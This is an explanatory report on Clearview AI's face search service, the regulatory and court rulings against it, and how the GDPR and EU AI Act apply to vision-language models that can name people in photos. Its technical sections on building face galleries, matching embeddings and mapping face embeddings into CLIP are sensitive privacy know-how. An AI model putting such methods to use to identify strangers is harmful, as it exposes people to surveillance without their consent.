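# Clearview AI, the EU biometric-identification rules and limits on identifying people with general-purpose vision-language models

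## How face search services and vision-language models identify people

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells a face search service, which takes a photo of a face and returns matching photos, with their sources, from a large collection. Clearview copied that collection from public websites without asking the people in the pictures. Five European data protection authorities have found its practices unlawful, according to *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a case page by Privacy International, the campaign group behind two of the complaints. Canadian regulators reached the same view in 2021. AI developers have also released vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models are general-purpose, meaning that one model can do many different tasks and go into many products. Some can name the person in a photo, although nobody built them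 for surveillance. This raises the question of whether a company may publish a general-purpose model that can identify people if it may not sell a face search service.

Face search services and vision-language models get from a face to a name in quite different ways. The law covers particular steps in that process, so how it applies to each technology depends partly on which steps the technology uses.

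### Clearview's pipeline

The most detailed public account comes from litigation. Clearview appealed against a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and its general counsel gave evidence to a tribunal in November 2022. The Upper Tribunal set out and preserved the findings of fact in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The dispute over jurisdiction continues, and Clearview has permission to appeal again, according to an update the ICO added to its notice *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

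Clearview collects images with crawlers, programs that visit public web pages and copy the images they find, whether or not they show faces. One general crawler gathers most of the images. Others target single sites that host many images, and contractors supply some images too. Clearview's own crawler avoids sites that use robots.txt, a text file with instructions for crawlers, to block search engines, but the contractors' crawlers ignore those files. In 2020 Clearview told Canadian investigators that its crawler respected robots.txt, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). By the time of the UK hearing, that was true only of the in-house crawler. None of the crawlers collects images from password-protected pages.

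The crawler copies each image along with its web address, any caption and, for a social media photo, the profile's link, name and description. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images had location coordinates, since platforms usually strip them on upload.

Software then discards the images without a face, and a neural network turns each remaining face into a face embedding, a list of numbers computed so that photos of the same person give similar lists. Clearview's lists have 512 numbers. The network is trained to tell people apart, and no single number has to correspond to a facial feature that a person could point to. Popular accounts tend to describe the numbers as measurements, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw, which is helpful but not quite accurate. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech article on Clearview, also describes them this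 way.

The service stores the embeddings in a database that places similar faces near each other, which makes searching fast. It keeps the photos and the copied text in separate stores, linked to the embeddings. The embeddings, photos and text together form a reference gallery, the collection the service compares new faces against. A client, typically a police force or security agency, uploads a photo. The same network computes the photo's embedding, and the system finds the closest embeddings in the gallery. The client gets a list of thumbnails with descriptions and links to the pages the photos came from. Clearview also keeps the uploaded photo.

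The service returns links to web pages, and a human reads the name there. Clearview told the Canadian investigators that it was essentially an image search engine and held no information about names. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the UK finding that its crawlers copy profile names. The discrepancy matters little to the person in the photo, because the link leads to the name whether or not Clearview stores it.

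The Canadian regulators put the gallery at over three billion images in 2021, and Vlačihová gives more than 60 billion as of May 2025. The latest figure, 70+ billion, comes from an undated company profile on a trade news site, Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. One person may appear in hundreds of these images, so the totals are not counts of people. Clearview restricts its service to government clients, but PimEyes, another face search service, is open to the public.

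### How a vision-language model arrives at a name

A vision-language model can name a person without having a gallery to search. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design with three parts: an image encoder, a projection layer and a language model. The language model works in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The image encoder *g* turns the picture *X* into numerical features, and the projection layer *W* converts those features into a series of tokens the language model can process, *H* = *W*·*g*(*X*). The language model then takes the picture's tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and continues it, token by token. If the question is "Who is this?", the most likely continuation may be a name.

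Vision-language models can likely link faces to names because of their training. Many of them contain CLIP, an image encoder trained on about 400 million images with accompanying text. Training made CLIP's numerical representation of each image more similar to that of its text, so when captions name the person shown, CLIP learns to associate the face with the name. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) used this association to test whether CLIP had trained on photos of a particular person. The test queried CLIP with several photos of the person and was very accurate.

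Cohen and colleagues also looked at where in the language model the identity takes shape. They ran an open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on two pictures of different subjects. At a chosen layer, they copied the internal values at the picture's positions from one run into the other, then checked which name came out. When they did this in the first half of the model, the output was mostly the name of the subject whose values they had copied. From about layer 20 the swap stopped affecting the name, which means the identity had already moved from the picture's positions to the text. In two related models this change came at layers 17 and 24. Most of the subjects in their dataset were celebrities, but it also included landmarks, paintings and logos. Such a model computes the name across many layers, and the link between face and name exists only in its weights, the numbers set by training. It does not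 fetch a stored photo or compare one face with another at any step.

### Clues and outside tools

A vision-language model can identify someone from a memorized face, but the photo often contains easier clues, such as a conference badge, a caption, a numbered shirt or a shop front in a small town. A model that reads "Dr. A. Novak" off a badge has named the person without using the face.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, measured how much such details help. They tested four recent models that write out their reasoning before answering, using questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the models had the knowledge they needed. They inserted a telling detail from the image into a failed line of reasoning, just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. This raised recognition by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting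 nothing, while a general description of the image raised it by only 2.1 points. Inserting the detail after the model had committed to a wrong name still raised recognition by 7.2 points. In one example, a painting, the keys beside a seated man identify him as Saint Peter. The images included landmarks and artworks as well as people, so the figures do not apply directly to snapshots of strangers. They suggest, however, that a correct name is weak evidence of face recognition unless the tester has removed such clues.

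The remaining method is to use a tool outside the model. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of how well models follow long videos, uses software that computes face embeddings for cast photos from an online film database, matches the faces in the video against them, and draws each character's name beside the face. Faces without a clear match are labeled "Unknown". The vision-language model only has to read the labels. This approach is convenient for researchers because it needs no training and works with any model. It also complicates regulation, because a model that remembers no faces can still help identify people once somebody supplies a gallery of named photos.

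Vision-language models also make far fewer errors when another source supplies the subject's name. On a benchmark of questions about pictured subjects, Min and colleagues traced 76.3% of the errors to misrecognition. Naming the subject in the question eliminated 84.9% of those errors, so the models contained a lot of information about subjects they could not recognise.

Lacsina reported in September 2026, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, that Clearview was also testing a tool that combines face search with AI. The tool identifies a person by matching their face against Clearview's gallery, then uses AI to search for their possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts and compile them into a dossier.

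### Verification, identification and the missing gallery

Face recognition covers two easily confused tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, looks for a person among everyone on file. The legal term "biometric identification" means establishing who someone is by comparing their bodily features with stored features of known people.

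The more photos a face search service compares, the more false matches it produces at a given error rate. An error rate of one false match per million comparisons of different people (a figure invented for illustration) would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but it would produce about 70,000 false matches in a single search of 70 billion stored photos. A service on that scale has to show only the closest matches and leave the user to judge them.

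General models can attempt verification without special preparation. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a trial of 15 open models on 3,200 pairs of face photos, from which the four best went on to a larger test. Each model was prompted only for a similarity score from 0 to 1. Anyone with a folder of labelled photos could use the same method to identify someone, by comparing a new photo with each one in the folder. This is feasible for a hundred colleagues but impractical for billions of faces, because the model must process every pair afresh, whereas a face search service computes each embedding once and stores it.

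Without a folder or a gallery, the model can rely only on what it learned in training, so it identifies famous people more reliably. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) gave CLIP photos from a public test set and a list of candidate names. They used the number of photos of each person in the set as a rough measure of how often that person appears on the web. CLIP picked the right name 16.0% of the time for people with a single photo, 51.3% for those with 11 to 50, and 87.1% for those with 51 or more. Even the 16.0% probably overstates how well CLIP remembers private people, because it chose from a list, while a model asked "Who is this?" has to produce the name unaided. Clearview's service does not depend on how often a person appears online, since a single photo on a public page is enough to put them in its gallery.

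Whether a model names someone depends on the model as well as the person's fame, because models differ a good deal in what they retain or disclose. In a small probe in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter model InternVL3.5 named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photos of each. It named Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four photos and never named Lionel Messi, twice mistaking him for Ronaldo. It sometimes answered that it could not identify the person. An outside observer cannot tell from such an answer whether the model has no link between the face and a name or its developer used refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights.

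Vision-language models have no gallery of faces to search, but one of them, CLIP, can also identify some well-known people from the embeddings that face recognition networks produce. Rubab and colleagues fitted a simple linear conversion from these embeddings to CLIP's embedding format. With converted embeddings from the best network, CLIP picked the right celebrity from 500 names 63.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% when it had the photo. None of those celebrities were used to fit the conversion. Clearview told Canadian investigators that its own embeddings are hashed, or scrambled, and useless outside its app. Nobody has tried this method on Clearview's embeddings, but unprotected embeddings of well-known people could be used outside the app to identify them.

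### Who runs the model, and who answers for it

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The operator can screen requests, log them, change the model or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so others can download, run and change it. The researchers in the face verification trial downloaded their models from a public repository and ran them on their own graphics card, so the developers could neither see the faces nor stop the comparison.

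Two bodies of law apply, and they use different categories. The first, data protection law, governs the handling of information about identifiable people and consists of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its close UK counterpart. Its main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The ICO treated Clearview as a controller. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data, and Vlačihová explains that a photo of a face becomes biometric data only when an algorithm extracts the embedding. It is much less clear whether a vision-language model's internal features also count as biometric data.

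The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI as a product. It bans a few practices, including building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means automatically collecting images from the internet or CCTV without focusing on particular people. Most of its other duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or general-purpose model and places it on the EU market, or on the deployer, who uses an AI system under their own authority.

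The EU AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds what makes it usable, such as an interface, instructions or a connection to a search tool. Clearview sells a finished system, and a police force that uses it is the deployer. A developer who posts weights online has provided a model. If a start-up builds those weights into an app that names people at trade fairs, the start-up is the provider of a system, and an events company that uses the app at the door is its deployer. A company that runs its own chatbot on its own model is the provider of both. Someone who downloads the same weights and uses them privately to name strangers in holiday photos is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

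## What regulators and courts decided about Clearview AI

Privacy regulators in at least eight countries have ruled against Clearview since 2021. They examined much the same conduct and agreed it was unlawful, but their remedies range from deleting one person's data in Austria to a €30.5 million fine in the Netherlands. The dates and fines for France, Italy, Greece and Austria in this table come from Privacy International.

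| Authority | Date | Order | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners) | February 2021; binding provincial orders in December 2021 | Stop the service in Canada, stop collecting, delete | None |
| Australia (Information Commissioner) | October 2021 | Stop collecting, delete | None |
| France (CNIL) | 16 December 2021 | Stop, and delete within two months | €20 million in October 2022, then €5.2 million in May 2023, for not complying |
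| Italy (Garante) | 10 February 2022 | Stop, delete | €20 million |
| UK (ICO) | 18 May 2022 | Stop collecting and using UK residents' data, delete | £7,552,800 |
| Greece (Hellenic DPA) | 13 July 2022 | Stop collecting, delete | €20 million |
| Austria (DSB) | 10 May 2023 | Delete one complainant's data; no general ban | None |
| Netherlands (AP) | September 2024 | End the violations | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continuing |

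Canada's federal commissioner can only make recommendations, so the three provinces issued their own orders after the joint report. Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" the fines, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. In the United States, the main pressure has come from private lawsuits. A federal appeals court has thrown out a class settlement (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*).

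The UK case has produced a detailed judgment, but only on jurisdiction. No UK tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. The ICO says it did, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, will rule on that only if the ICO's jurisdiction is upheld in Clearview's latest appeal. For now, the UK findings of unlawful conduct are a regulator's view, though they carry some weight because several other regulators agree.

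### The photos and the embeddings

In the UK, Clearview did not dispute that its stored photos and the text it copied with them are personal data. The First-tier Tribunal also said, in a passage the Upper Tribunal reproduces, that the face embeddings are biometric data. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that come from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Clearview's embeddings closely fit this definition. The tribunal accepted that they do not work outside Clearview's own system, but that did not change their legal status. The embedding Clearview makes from a client's uploaded photo is also biometric data.

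Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The exception closest to Clearview's case covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Privacy International argued in its complaints that this exception could not apply. In the UK case, the ICO's barrister took Clearview's witness through the material the company held on one man, which included police mugshots he is unlikely to have published himself. Even someone who posts their own holiday photo has not obviously published an embedding that lets a stranger find other photos of them.

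Clearview could not rely on public availability for the ordinary photos either. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview copied only publicly available images, but still treated copying them as collecting personal data and keeping them as storing it, both of which the GDPR covers. The ICO ordered Clearview to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data that is publicly available on the internet, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*. Canadian private-sector privacy law generally requires consent, with an exception for certain publicly available information, but the Canadian commissioners held that the exception did not cover photos taken from social media and the wider web.

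### Legal basis, transparency and erasure

The GDPR requires every use of personal data to have one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Clearview had no consent from the people in its photos and no contract with them. That left legitimate interests, which allows a company to use data when necessary for its own purposes, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh those purposes. The ICO found that Clearview had breached Article 6. In France, the CNIL rejected legitimate interests because the processing was massive and intrusive, and because people whose photos are online do not reasonably expect a company to use them in a face search tool for the police.

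Legitimate interests alone would not have been enough for Clearview. They are a legal basis under Article 6 but not one of the exceptions in Article 9, so a company that passes the balancing test can still be barred from using face embeddings. A company that collects photos without computing embeddings to identify people may only have to satisfy Article 6.

The Canadian commissioners asked whether a reasonable person would consider Clearview's purpose appropriate, since they had no list of legal bases to apply. They concluded that mass identification by a private company was inappropriate, particularly because it was unrelated to the reasons people had posted the photos.

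The ICO also found breaches of Article 14, which requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from another source, and of the rights to access, correct and erase data and to object to its use. Clearview had not contacted the people in its photos. It once let UK residents ask it to remove their images from the service, but they would first have to know that Clearview existed. In France, the CNIL found that Clearview limited access requests to two a year and to data from the previous twelve months, and that it answered some people only after repeated requests.

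Deleting the data of a whole country's residents is harder than deleting the data of one person who sends in a photo. The UK evidence includes one approach Clearview might take, which it used in Illinois. After a settlement there in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photos with Illinois coordinates. It also stopped computing embeddings from photos on servers with Illinois addresses, or from sites with words such as "Chicago" in the web address. But very few of its photos have coordinates, and a similar filter for the UK would miss a picture of a Londoner on an American news site. Clearview could comply more fully by deleting much more of its gallery than the order strictly requires, which may be why it regards deletion orders as such a threat.

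### Clearview as a controller

A company that only processes data on a client's instructions has fewer duties than a controller. Clearview accepted that it was the controller for building the gallery, so the dispute was about whether it was also the controller for searches.

The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview and the client are joint controllers for searches. Clearview decides the purpose, because it sells the service only for law enforcement and national security. Both decide the means, since the client supplies the photo and Clearview does the matching. The client must judge whether the results, up to 120 thumbnails, show the same person. The tribunal still considered Clearview more than a software supplier, because it had built and maintained the gallery and carried out every search on its own system.

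That last fact limits the holding's scope. A company that gives away software and never sees what users do with it has a much weaker connection to each search, even if it is clearly the controller of any data it collected to make the software.

### "Monitoring of behaviour" as a test of jurisdiction

Clearview had no office in the UK when the ICO acted. UK clients had run 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020, but after that all of Clearview's clients were abroad. The ICO therefore relied on Article 3(2)(b) of the GDPR, which applies to a company established outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour within the EU. The UK GDPR has the same rule for people in the UK.

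The GDPR does not define "behaviour", so the First-tier Tribunal suggested a rough linguistic test, that a description of behaviour will contain a verb. A person's height or name is not behaviour, but where they are, whom they spend time with and what they are carrying can be. On this view, identifying someone is not monitoring by itself. Clearview's clients go further by using the results to work out where a person has been or to build an account of their life, often in order to arrest them.

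The tribunal decided in October 2023 that Clearview's clients were monitoring behaviour and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. It did not think Clearview itself was monitoring anyone, since computing embeddings and arranging them by similarity was "an automated, mathematical exercise". Clearview still won, because the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law and the tribunal thought that work for foreign police and security agencies fell within that exclusion.

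The Upper Tribunal overturned this result on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion concerns the division of powers between the EU and its member states and does not apply to private companies that serve foreign governments. Clearview also could not rely on the rules of international law that protect foreign states, because it did not claim to be a state body or the agent of one. The judges rejected the ICO's fourth ground of appeal, that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered jurisdiction over the UK trial, because the ICO had not pressed the point before that tribunal.

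They also rejected the claim that Clearview was not monitoring anyone. They compared Clearview mainly to a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Clearview likewise collects and sorts photos so that clients can later look people up. They thought it made no difference that Clearview arranges its gallery by face rather than by behaviour, since anyone who wants to follow a person's behaviour would naturally organise the file by person.

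The material on the man with the mugshots shows what such a file can hold before any client searches for him. It placed him in Memphis and showed him smoking, drinking, performing a particular song, holding a large quantity of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. Repeated photos with the same child suggested he might be a father. These details accumulated because the system linked photos of his face taken at different times, without using a tool that classifies behaviour.

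The ruling is broad, but the judges accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour is probably not monitoring. Clearview also analysed the photos and sorted them by person so that clients could search them. The decision also relied on Clearview's purpose, which was clear from its marketing. Training materials called "Lunch and Learn" presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as to name them. Privacy International has warned about people using public generative AI tools for face recognition, and links this to the harms the tribunal described. The tribunal's reasoning does not by itself cover such tools, because a company that trains a general-purpose model has not necessarily sorted anything by person or collected photos for anyone to look people up.

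### The Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal on 19–21 October 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal, relying on written arguments from Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side. Clearview's own written arguments were not published with them. The fullest public record of both sides' arguments on these points is from the Upper Tribunal hearing in June 2025, and they may have changed their arguments since.

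The first ground is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Clearview told the Upper Tribunal that harvesting and indexing data is not monitoring unless somebody analyses the data or uses it in some further way. It said that its staff cannot see the data and that it does not sort anything by behaviour. The ICO answered that automated collection on this scale, organised by person, is exactly what the GDPR was written to deal with. It pointed to Recital 24, an introductory passage in the regulation that refers to the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview again denied monitoring behaviour and argued that a deletion order could end its business.

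The second is whether Clearview's processing is "related to" monitoring by its clients. Clearview argued that the rule covers only the company that does the monitoring, that it should be read narrowly because it applies abroad, and that a foreign supplier cannot be expected to know what each client does with its results. The ICO relied on the ordinary meaning of "related to" and on guidance from the EU's data protection authorities in which one company's work is related to another's monitoring. This looks like Clearview's weaker point. Its barrister conceded at the Upper Tribunal that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on an ordinary reading of the words.

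The third ground concerns the clients' status as foreign states. UK data protection law does not apply to what a foreign government does, so Clearview argued that the law must ignore the government's monitoring, leaving no monitoring to which Clearview's processing could be related. Otherwise, it said, the UK would be indirectly regulating foreign states. The ICO replied that its notices were addressed to a private company, and that Article 3 does not require the related monitoring to be regulated too. It also objected that if a UK police force used Clearview, separate law enforcement rules would cover the police, but on Clearview's argument no data protection law would cover Clearview.

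According to Privacy International, the appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whatever it decides about Clearview's clients. Clearview therefore has to win on the first of its three grounds and at least one of the others. If it succeeds, the UK fine and order would be overturned for lack of jurisdiction. The ruling would not decide whether Clearview's conduct was lawful, and it would not bind EU regulators, although they apply almost identical wording.

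### The Canadian courts

Clearview has also contested jurisdiction in Canada, where the test is whether the company's activity has a real and substantial connection to the place whose law is being applied. Monitoring is not part of that test. In December 2024, the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial commissioner's order and rejected the argument that the province's privacy law could not apply to a US company with no presence there. The British Columbia Court of Appeal gave a further ruling in February 2026, which supersedes the 2024 decision as the leading authority on the case.

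In May 2025, an Alberta court agreed that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview, but held that the law's narrow definition of publicly available information infringed freedom of expression. The law's consent rule would also have covered ordinary search engines, which copy and index public pages without asking everyone who appears on them. This is a serious objection to holding that copying public photos without consent is always unlawful, since that would also outlaw many useful services. The objection is weaker against decisions that rest on what Clearview did with the photos afterwards, because the court's concern was a consent rule that did not distinguish between purposes.

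### Which findings need a searchable gallery

Several of the holdings apply to any company that copies photos of people from the web in bulk, whatever it uses them for. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data even before anyone computes an embedding from it. Copying and storing the photo are both regulated, and the company that decides to do these things is the controller for them. It needs a legal basis and has to address the duty to inform people, and the fact that the photos were public is not enough to satisfy either requirement. The ICO also faulted Clearview for not carrying out a data protection impact assessment, a written assessment of the risks to people that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. A developer that scrapes photos to train a vision-language model may well need one too.

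The requirement for a legal basis applies generally, but Clearview's failure to meet it does not automatically mean that others would fail. The CNIL weighed a service that existed to identify strangers for the police. A developer that wants a model to describe pictures has a different purpose, so a regulator would have to do the weighing again. The finished model's ability to identify people would presumably count against the developer, but none of the Clearview decisions establishes how much.

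Rights of access and erasure also apply to both kinds of company. Clearview can find a person's photos by searching for their face, but a developer with a large folder of unsorted training images may be unable to do so without first building something like a face search service, which would be strange for a privacy regulator to require.

The findings on biometric data, joint control of searches and monitoring depend much more on the gallery. Most of their reasoning would not apply without the embeddings, the searches and the sorting by person. None of these decisions had to answer the separate question of whether a trained model's weights can themselves contain personal or biometric data.

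The monitoring test may matter less to model developers than the effort spent on it in the UK suggests. It is needed only when a company has no relevant establishment in the territory and offers nothing to people there. Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR also covers processing related to offering goods or services to people in the territory, even for free, so a California developer that offers its chatbot to people in London may fall under UK law. If the Court of Appeal's approach in an earlier case, *Soriano*, is right, the people in the developer's training photos need not be its users, though nobody argued the point in that case. A win for Clearview would mostly benefit similar companies that collect data about people in the UK and sell the results to clients elsewhere.

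## What the EU AI Act bans and what it leaves open

The regulators who ruled against Clearview applied general data protection law, which covers almost any handling of personal data. The AI Act instead bans a short list of practices, and each ban applies only when a case meets all of its conditions. Two concern identifying people. Article 5(1)(e) bans building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping. Article 5(1)(h) bans most police use of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people by their bodily features without their active involvement, typically from a distance. Other RBI is lawful under the Act but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

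The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed interpretation of both bans, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A narrow interpretation favours the developers of vision-language models, which are borderline cases under several definitions.

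### The ban on untargeted scraping

Article 5(1)(e) applies when four things are true at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system creates or expands a facial recognition database.
3. It does so through untargeted scraping with AI tools.
4. The face images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The ban covers building a facial recognition database, and other rules govern searching it. The European Commission defines a database as any collection of data "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". A facial recognition database is one that can match a face in a new picture against stored faces. It can be temporary or decentralised, and it can have other purposes as long as someone could use it for facial recognition. Clearview's database easily fits this definition because Clearview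 arranges its embeddings by similarity to make searching fast.

The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible. Respecting robots.txt does not exempt a crawler from the ban, including Clearview's in-house one. A tool that collects photos only of one suspect, or of a group defined in advance, is targeted and falls outside the ban. The Commission says a company would still be in breach if it scraped one group after another until it had nearly everyone, but it did not say how large a predefined group can be. Scraping the staff photos of one ministry would apparently be targeted, and scraping those of every civil servant in a country might be too.

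The Commission's worked example describes Clearview without naming it. In the example, a company scrapes face photos from social media, along with their web addresses and sometimes names, turns the faces into hashed mathematical representations, and matches users' photos against them. The ban does not apply if the scraping involves no AI. Clearview could argue that its scraping meets this condition, because its crawlers copy images whether or not they show faces, and the neural network processes them only afterwards. This argument seems weak, because the Act's test is whether an AI system creates the database, but a company that kept its crawler well separated from its face-matching software might try it.

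The European Commission treats a service that receives a photo of a person and searches the internet for matches as targeted scraping, and doubts that the matches would form a database. A vision-language model with a web search tool could work this way, searching for a stranger on request and keeping nothing afterwards. Article 5(1)(e) would probably not apply, although data protection law still could.

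The ban has no exception for the police. The Act excludes systems for purely military, defence or national security purposes, but it still covers a company that sells the same system to police forces and security agencies, as Clearview does.

The AI Act may reach less far abroad than the GDPR's monitoring rule. It covers a provider outside the EU that places its system on the EU market or puts it into service there, or whose system's output is used in the EU. A US company that scrapes Europeans' photos and sells searches only to US police may do none of these things. So although the Act would stop Clearview from selling its service in Europe, it would not necessarily stop the company from collecting images of Europeans' faces.

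### Photos scraped to train a model

The European Commission says the ban does not cover sets of face images used to train or test AI models "where the persons are not identified". It also does not cover face images scraped to build models that generate pictures of fictitious people, because those models do not recognise real people.

*EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, seems to contradict this. Its examples of banned practices include AI companies collecting millions of social media photos to train facial recognition models. The Commission's own chapter on scraping has no such example, and the Guidelines carry more weight than a paraphrase of them.

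CMS's example could still be right in some cases. Developers train face recognition networks to tell people apart, so they usually need to know which photos show the same person. A scraped collection sorted by person arguably identifies people, even if it labels them only by number, and it would take little work to turn it into a gallery. The Guidelines are also inconsistent. They define a facial recognition database by whether someone can use it for recognition, but they exclude face collections that nobody actually uses that way, so a labelled training set could fit both the definition and the exclusion.

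The captioned photos used to train a vision-language model are a harder case. Many captions name the person shown, so a developer cannot safely say that the people are "not identified". The reason for excluding image generators also does not apply if the finished model recognises real people. But a large store of images and captions is not organised for matching faces. Someone would have to compute and index face embeddings before they could check a new face against the collection. On the narrow reading, scraping captioned images for a general-purpose model therefore probably falls outside Article 5(1)(e), as long as the developer does not make the collection searchable by face. If a developer indexes its training images by face in order to find and delete particular people's photos, that index could itself look like a facial recognition database.

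Scraping that falls outside the ban may still be unlawful. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that the GDPR and copyright law can both apply to scraping faces to train image generators. The same reasoning applies to vision-language models.

### Galleries built before the ban

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that "create or expand" databases through untargeted scraping. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this does not seem to stop the police from searching a database built that way before the ban took effect, and calls this a possible legal gap. The European Commission similarly reads the ban as not applying to an older database that nobody expands through further AI-enabled scraping, although the database and its use must comply with data protection law.

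EU data protection law narrows this gap. The Commission says no legal basis in that law could justify untargeted scraping for a face recognition database, whether by a company or the police. This goes further than the Clearview decisions, in which regulators rejected one company's justifications. The Future of Privacy Forum also doubts that such scraping could comply with the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police work, which allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. The Forum leaves open whether European police could use a database created outside the EU.

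Clearview would struggle to rely on the gap, because its gallery has kept growing. A customer that only searches the gallery, such as a police force, may not be using a system that creates or expands one, particularly if the supplier runs the scraper separately. The force would still have to comply with the rules on identification.

### Definitions that depend on a reference gallery

Three definitions in Article 3 determine how far those rules extend. The Act calls a reference gallery a "reference database".

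Like the GDPR, the Act defines *biometric data* as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, but it omits the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The definition does not require a gallery of known faces for comparison. The features a vision-language model computes from a face might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if they are not under the GDPR.

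*Biometric identification* is the "automated recognition of physical, physiological and behavioural or psychological human features" to establish who someone is by comparing their biometric data with "biometric data of individuals stored in a database".

A *remote biometric identification (RBI) system* is an AI system for identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with those "contained in a reference database". This definition also requires a gallery, and it adds the condition about active involvement. Knowing about a camera is not active involvement. Someone who steps up to a scanner to enter a building is actively involved, so that system is not remote.

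Identification as the EU AI Act defines it requires a reference database, and the European Commission says that identification is impossible without one. In the everyday sense of the word, however, a vision-language model can identify a celebrity from its weights alone.

A vision-language model that names people only from memory is probably not a remote biometric identification (RBI) system, unless the Court of Justice reads the definitions broadly. The definitions require a comparison with stored biometric data of individuals, and a model that names someone from memory does not look up an entry for that person. Even CLIP, when it picks a name from a list, compares a picture with text, and a written name is not biometric data. A regulator could try to argue that the weights are themselves a reference database, because training on captioned photos stores links between faces and names, and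 the Commission accepts that a database can be decentralised.

A general-purpose vision-language model can become part of a biometric identification system as soon as somebody supplies a gallery of faces. For example, a security company might give the model a folder of named photos and ask which one matches a visitor on camera. The system is then comparing a face with stored faces, however small the folder is. The Act's bans also apply to general-purpose systems, so doing the comparison inside a general-purpose model makes no legal difference.

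The definition is also limited to systems *for the purpose of* identifying people. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* (2025) paraphrases it as covering systems *capable* of remote identification, which would include far more general-purpose systems. Many of these could perform the comparison if someone supplied the photos, but few developers offer them for that purpose.

The Act's rules on remote biometric identification (RBI) do not apply when a model works out who or where someone is without using biometric data, for example by reading a name badge or using shop signs to tell where a photo was taken. The result may be just as intrusive for the person in the photo.

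### Real-time identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It does not ban developing or selling such systems.

The ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. It does not cover a shopping centre that uses live face recognition for its own purposes to find shoplifters, but the same use is illegal if the police entrust the centre with the task. The ban applies in publicly accessible spaces, which are physical places open to an undetermined number of people, such as streets, shops, stations and ticketed concerts. Online spaces, prisons and border checkpoints do not count.

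"Real-time" includes short delays, so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly before running a search. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. It adds that the ban may apply to an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database for the face. If the officer instead asked a chatbot who the person was, and the chatbot had no reference database of faces, the ban would not apply on the Act's wording.

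The Act allows real-time RBI where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- To search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack.
- To locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

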